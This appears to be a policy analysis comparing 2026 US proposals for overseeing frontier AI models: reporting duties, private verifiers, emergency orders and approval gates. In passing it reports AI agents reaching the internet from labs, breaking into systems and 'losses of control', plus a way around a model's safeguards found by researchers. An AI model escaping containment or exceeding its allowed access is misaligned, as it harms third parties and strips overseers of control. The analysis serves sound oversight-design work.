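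Exemptions also have drawbacks. According to SEC figures cited by GAO, 4% of the young companies exempt from the auditor's check had to make a material correction to their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 1.5% of the largest companies. Young companies probably make more mistakes anyway, so the exemption explains at most part of the gap. Exempting small AI developers could be riskier, because their models can do as much damage as a large developer's, while investors in a small company can lose only what they put in.

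Testing duties should therefore depend on what a model can do, even if the paperwork depends on the developer's size. Small companies would then need help with the cost. In Mulcahy's data, drug companies outside the top 20 spent 38% more on research for each month a patient spent in a trial. A government laboratory that tested small developers' models for free would reduce a similar disadvantage in AI.

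Delay can also hurt a new company more than an established one. In the example above, the developer had an older model to sell during the review. A start-up with only one product would lose all the income from those 30 days and would still have to pay its staff. A regulator could review such companies' models first, or let them sell to a limited group of customers while they wait.

### The cost of a missed danger

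A full estimate of a rule's cost would subtract the harm the rule prevents. Suppose officials review 20 models a year, and each review costs the developer $60 million. If waiting costs customers another $60 million per model, the total is $2.4 billion a year. If a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, the reviews would have to lower its annual probability by 2.4 percentage points to break even.

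Nobody can yet say with confidence whether approval reviews would prevent enough harm to justify their cost. The known break-ins by AI agents did modest damage, so there is no record of disasters to calculate a rate from. Officials don't know what share of dangerous models their tests catch, or how often an attacker who lost access to one model would find another just as good. Slightly different guesses about these figures can change whether a review seems worth its cost.

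The benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley were also hard to measure, even though thousands of companies publish accounts every year. Coates and Srinivasan judged the benefits at least ten times as difficult to estimate as the direct costs. A decade of research had not settled whether the act did more good than harm. Restatements had become less common and less serious, but almost every large company came under the act at once, so researchers had few similar companies outside it to help them judge whether the act was the cause.

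They recommend that lawmakers design rules so that researchers can measure the effects later. For frontier models, a legislature could require the regulator to record how long each model waited, what the extra tests cost and which dangers the reviewers found that the developer had missed. If the reviewers found nothing new in 50 models, but could find a danger planted to test them, officials would have reason to shorten the wait.

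## Choosing a combination and testing it on real cases

By December 2026 American lawmakers and developers had proposed several ways to combine reports, outside checks and a power to stop a model, but Congress had enacted none of them. Most would not create an approval gate, because the developer would decide when to release a model unless someone found a grave danger. They differ on how grave the danger must be and whether officials should examine the model beforehand.

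| Proposal | What triggers action | Who tests | Who decides | Appeal | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, checked by licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing, then federal court | Final orders; redacted reports |
| Secure AI Development Act (Senate) | Planned release of a highly capable model | The government | The developer | None needed | Unclear; guidance goes to the developer |
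| Senate negotiators' draft | A model that officials judge unsafe | Unsettled; the developer must show reasonable care | The government | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Registered private evaluators | A court | In court | Unclear |
| White House accord | None; the commitments are voluntary | Auditors the companies hire | The developer | None needed | No legal duty to publish |
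| Body modelled on FINRA | A breach of the body's rules | The body's own examiners | The body, under a federal agency | To the agency, then the courts | Disciplinary decisions |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. At that point, the July bill was still the only complete text.

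The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computation threshold as SB 53 but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. One that has spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed verifier. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover many well-funded laboratories that SB 53's heavier duties miss, but not one that has sold almost nothing.

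The bill would close several other gaps in California's law. Developers would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of what they publish. Fines of up to $1 million would accrue daily. Help with a "cyber weapon" would count as a catastrophic risk even when a human carries out the attack.

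But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer that read the term narrowly might report very few such events. The bill also lets the department raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even though improving training methods are a reason to lower it.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. To meet the standard, a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. FDA officials weigh drugs similarly, but they have trial results. The verifier must report at least every six months, and the government gets the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't soften it first.

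Supporters prefer private verifiers because they expect such verifiers to adapt faster than a federal agency. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill leaves technical standards out of the statute and draws on the industry's specialists. In June, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued for letting state attorneys general see the reports and enforce the law too, so that oversight wouldn't depend on the federal government alone.

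However, the developer would still choose its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a fix. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than a model needs.

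Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the lack of whistleblower protection. The omission is serious, because employees expose more corporate fraud than official auditors do. Any member of the public could report an incident, but a confidential form doesn't stop a company from firing the person it suspects of filling it in.

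The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on reporting, audits and incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. General laws would remain in force, so California could probably still sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

### How an emergency order would work

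The bill gives the commerce secretary power to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release. The process has four steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
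3. To issue a final order, the secretary must state the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

Anyone who breaks an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they do so wilfully.

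This process would supply the written reasons and the appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes an August letter in which Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could probably still use export controls.

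The provisional stage gives officials a lot of freedom. They don't have to publish the order, and the developer can challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds, though Congress is told within three days. If a model has a commercial life of six months, a 45-day provisional order would take up a quarter of it. At the $2 million a day used earlier to illustrate the cost of delay, the developer would lose $90 million.

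The word "imminent" could also cause trouble. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this covers any serious risk that exists today, even if an attack might be years away. A court might instead give the word its everyday meaning and allow an order only when harm is close. Congress should specify which meaning it intends, because the everyday meaning would rule out most orders based on test results alone.

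### Access without power, and power without access

The Secure AI Development Act, a bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reports voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). California, by contrast, requires incident reports but no government tests.

Warner's bill would give the government 45 days of access to covered models. It covers models based on what they can do rather than how much computation was used to train them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The NSA's director would share guidance with the developer, but the developer could ignore it because the bill requires neither approval nor fixes. If officials found a dangerous capability, they would have to persuade the developer to act or rely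 on another law.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness. A developer could publish its risk report on the day of release, and the verifier's report might not be due for months. The secretary could therefore have the power to stop a release but lack the evidence to justify it until the model was on sale. Combining Warner's early access with the House bill's emergency orders would fix both problems without making every developer wait for approval.

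(Warner has also proposed a SAFE AI Act, but it concerns sexual images of children. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), it would set up a federal testing process and bar agencies from buying models that can produce such images. A similar purchasing rule could give developers some reason to submit to tests for other dangers, but only if they want government customers.)

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

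Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft built around a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Stan reported that the government could block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws.

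A duty of care works well for dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, but developers have little idea in advance what will satisfy an official. A published standard for each danger would help, for the same reason that a fixed standard did well in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

The senators haven't agreed on how far their bill should go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described it as the most likely route to action this year. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election.

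In June, Anthropic called for rules that go "beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had written and been showing to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

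Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion about the risk. This is better because an assessment can go on for weeks after someone has found the main problem.

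The government would also need a court order to block a model. This is a good safeguard against officials who want to punish a company, but the model could stay available during the court case. If the model's weights were about to be made public, even a short delay could make the order useless.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. The company had an interest in the draft's limits, since the government had taken two of its models offline in June. But it has also pressed for binding rules that would cost it money.

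The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September agreed only to independent audits and internal controls. The accord gives nobody new power to stop a model that an auditor finds dangerous. It could still be useful practice for auditors, who will learn which records they need before a law requires developers to hand them over.

### A body that the industry pays for

Another option is a private regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its costs. It writes rules, which usually need the SEC's approval, and inspects its members. It can also expel a broker, who then can't do business with the public.

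Such a body could afford better testers than the government now employs. If six frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, the body would have 12 times the budget of the federal testing centre. It could also set rules for experiments inside a laboratory, because developers would have to join before releasing anything. Membership would work like an approval gate for companies, without separate permission for each model.

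The comparison with FINRA is weak because an AI body would have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one hardly affects its income. A body with six members would lose a sixth of its income by expelling one, and all six would share an interest in lenient rules. FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had failed to follow up credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. A federal agency would need to control the AI body's budget and rules, and run some tests of its own.

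### Five situations under four designs

These proposals are easier to judge against events that have already happened. Take four simplified designs:

- **Public disclosure only.** The developer publishes its safety framework and its test results when it releases a model.
- **Confidential reporting with outside checks.** The developer must test, tell a regulator about dangerous findings and escapes within 72 hours, and give evaluators access. The regulator can fine it for hiding something but can't stop a model.
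- **Release gate.** The developer needs permission before outsiders can use a model, but has no duties before it applies.
- **Reporting with an emergency power to block.** This adds a power to halt a model's training, internal use or release to the second design.

Each cell in the table gives who would learn of the danger, when, and who could act.

| Situation | Public disclosure only | Confidential reporting with outside checks | Release gate | Reporting with an emergency power |
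|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer finds a capability and announces it (Mythos) | The public, when the developer publishes; the developer can act | The regulator, within days; the developer and warned defenders can act | The regulator, when the developer applies; it can refuse | The regulator, within days; it can block, and defenders can prepare |
| Internal testing harms outsiders (Hugging Face) | The victim, during the attack; the victim and developer can act | The regulator, perhaps weeks before; the developer can act | The victim, during the attack; the victim and developer can act | The regulator, perhaps weeks before; it can halt tests if the danger is grave enough |
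| Outsiders find a weakness after release (Fable) | The finders, then the developer; the developer can act | The finders, then the regulator within days; the developer can act | The finders, then perhaps the regulator; it can act if it may withdraw permission | The finders, then the regulator within days; it can restrict access |
| AI speeds up a company's research (Anthropic's S-1) | The public, if and when the company chooses; the company can act | Evaluators and the regulator, perhaps months earlier; the company can act | Probably nobody outside; the company can act | Evaluators and the regulator, perhaps months earlier; the regulator can act if the law covers this danger |
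| Nobody has elicited the capability | Victims, after misuse; the developer can act | Perhaps an evaluator, before release; the developer can act | Perhaps an official tester, before release; the regulator can refuse | Perhaps an evaluator, before release; the regulator can block |

**Mythos** is the easiest case because Anthropic found the model's hacking skills itself and held the model back, though no law required it to. A gate or an emergency power would have added a safeguard only if Anthropic had wanted to release the model anyway. Confidential reporting would still have helped, since officials could have warned hospitals and power companies within days. Under a release gate, officials might have had to wait until Anthropic applied for approval. Under public disclosure, attackers would have got the warning at the same time as everyone else.

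The FRONTIER Act would not guarantee such an early warning, because its 72-hour rule covers incidents, and a test that reveals a new skill is not an incident if nothing escapes. A reporting law needs a separate deadline for telling the regulator about dangerous test results.

In the Hugging Face case, public disclosure did little before the harm occurred. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have required OpenAI to disclose, about five weeks before the attack, that an agent had reached the internet in May. An evaluator could also have spotted the missing monitoring by then. A release gate would not have helped, because the attack came from a laboratory.

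The emergency power would have helped less than it appears to, because an order in June might not have been lawful. An agent that reaches the internet and does no damage is hardly evidence that 50 people might die. The FRONTIER Act has a more useful provision for this situation, which would let the department require an extra assessment of the largest developers after any critical incident. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to add rules on containing models.

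**Fable** shows what a power to block adds after release. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards that no pre-release test had caught. Under disclosure or confidential reporting, Anthropic could have repaired the safeguards while customers kept using the model, but nobody could have forced it to. Under a gate, officials could have acted only if the law let them withdraw an approval. An emergency power would have let them restrict access at once, as they did in June using export controls.

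The FRONTIER Act's appeal might not have ended that suspension any sooner, because the controls lasted 18 days and the secretary would have had 30 days to decide after Anthropic asked for a hearing. The hearing would still have forced officials to show their evidence. It would also have raised the question of whether the bill counts a model's help when other AI models can do the same things, as Anthropic argued they could. The bill is unclear on this. It counts only help that "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, but its exemption for public information applies only when the information can be found somewhere other than an AI model.

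The bill has another gap in this case. Its four kinds of critical incident do not include a way around a model's safeguards, so the researchers would have had no formal channel for reporting it. Yet the bill would stop states from requiring developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Congress should either require those reports itself or let the states do so.

With **faster AI research**, the danger is a trend across a whole company. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold by mid-July, nearly four months before the company told investors it had. An evaluator with access to internal records and a duty to inform the regulator could have reported this during those months. Reports on individual models, or a gate that examined each model separately, would probably have missed the trend.

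An emergency power might not help, because doubling the speed of research doesn't directly cause deaths. The FRONTIER Act requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its definition of that risk doesn't mention research that outpaces safety work. If legislators want officials to respond to such research, they should specify what officials may require, such as tighter security or a new risk assessment before the company trains its next model.

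If nobody has elicited a dangerous capability, no design that relies on the developer's own tests will catch it. An outside evaluator helps only if it uses different methods from the developer's. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and the evaluator each catch half of dangerous capabilities. A quarter will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but half will if they use the same methods and make the same mistakes.

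A gate faces the same limit, but it gives the developer a strong reason to run a demanding test if the official insists on one. A limited release can help more if the model stays on the developer's computers, because hundreds of skilled users will try things that neither testing team thought of, and the developer can still switch the model off. Once someone finds the capability, an emergency power is the quickest way to respond.

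### What would justify adding a gate

The main difference between a gate and an emergency power is that a gate keeps a model off the market while officials are unsure about it, whereas an emergency power lets it go on sale. Keeping it off the market makes sense if officials are likely to learn something by waiting, or if a mistake would be permanent. It may also make sense if they have good reason not to believe the developer.

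A regulator can measure how reliable its tests are by planting dangerous models among harmless ones, but it needs to plant many. If testers catch eight planted models out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The regulator should also check whether two teams working independently reach the same answer, and whether outsiders later find dangers that the tests missed. It could then introduce a gate for one danger at a time, because good tests for hacking would not justify holding back a model over biological weapons if the tests for those were still poor.

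**Irreversible harm.** Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a gate makes every model wait 30 days and catches half the dangerous ones. If officials could otherwise cut off a dangerous model 13 days after its release, the gate would prevent an average of 0.65 days of danger per model. A day of danger would then have to be about 46 times as bad as a day of waiting to justify the gate. If the weights were public and the danger lasted 300 days, the gate would prevent an average of 15 days of danger per model, and a day of danger would have to be only twice as bad as a day of waiting.

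These figures don't count the harmless models that a gate would wrongly block, but they show why the release of weights is the best place to start. A gate there could be worthwhile even with mediocre tests. A single catastrophic misuse of a hosted model could also do irreversible harm, so a model that might help someone start a pandemic should have to pass a gate even if its developer can switch it off.

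If one developer hides a dangerous result, the regulator could require approval for that developer's models only. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait cost the developer $60 million, so a two-year requirement covering four releases would cost it $240 million. If officials caught one offender in three, the expected penalty would be $80 million, twice the $40 million cost of confidentially reporting a bad result. The threat of this requirement could therefore be enough to deter most developers from hiding dangerous results.

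Officials would have to distinguish concealment from ignorance. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control, but a company that had no duty to report the others hasn't necessarily broken a promise to a regulator. Under a clear reporting duty, the same omissions would be good evidence of concealment. Because the developer supplies the application, an approval gate imposed on a dishonest developer works only if officials run their own tests or inspect the original records.

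If several developers concealed results despite heavy penalties, an industry-wide gate would be easier to justify. Congress could write such conditions into a reporting law now and let the regulator introduce a gate when the evidence shows they have been met, subject to court review. Each gate should expire after two years unless the regulator can show that it has used the gate to find dangers the developers missed or hid.
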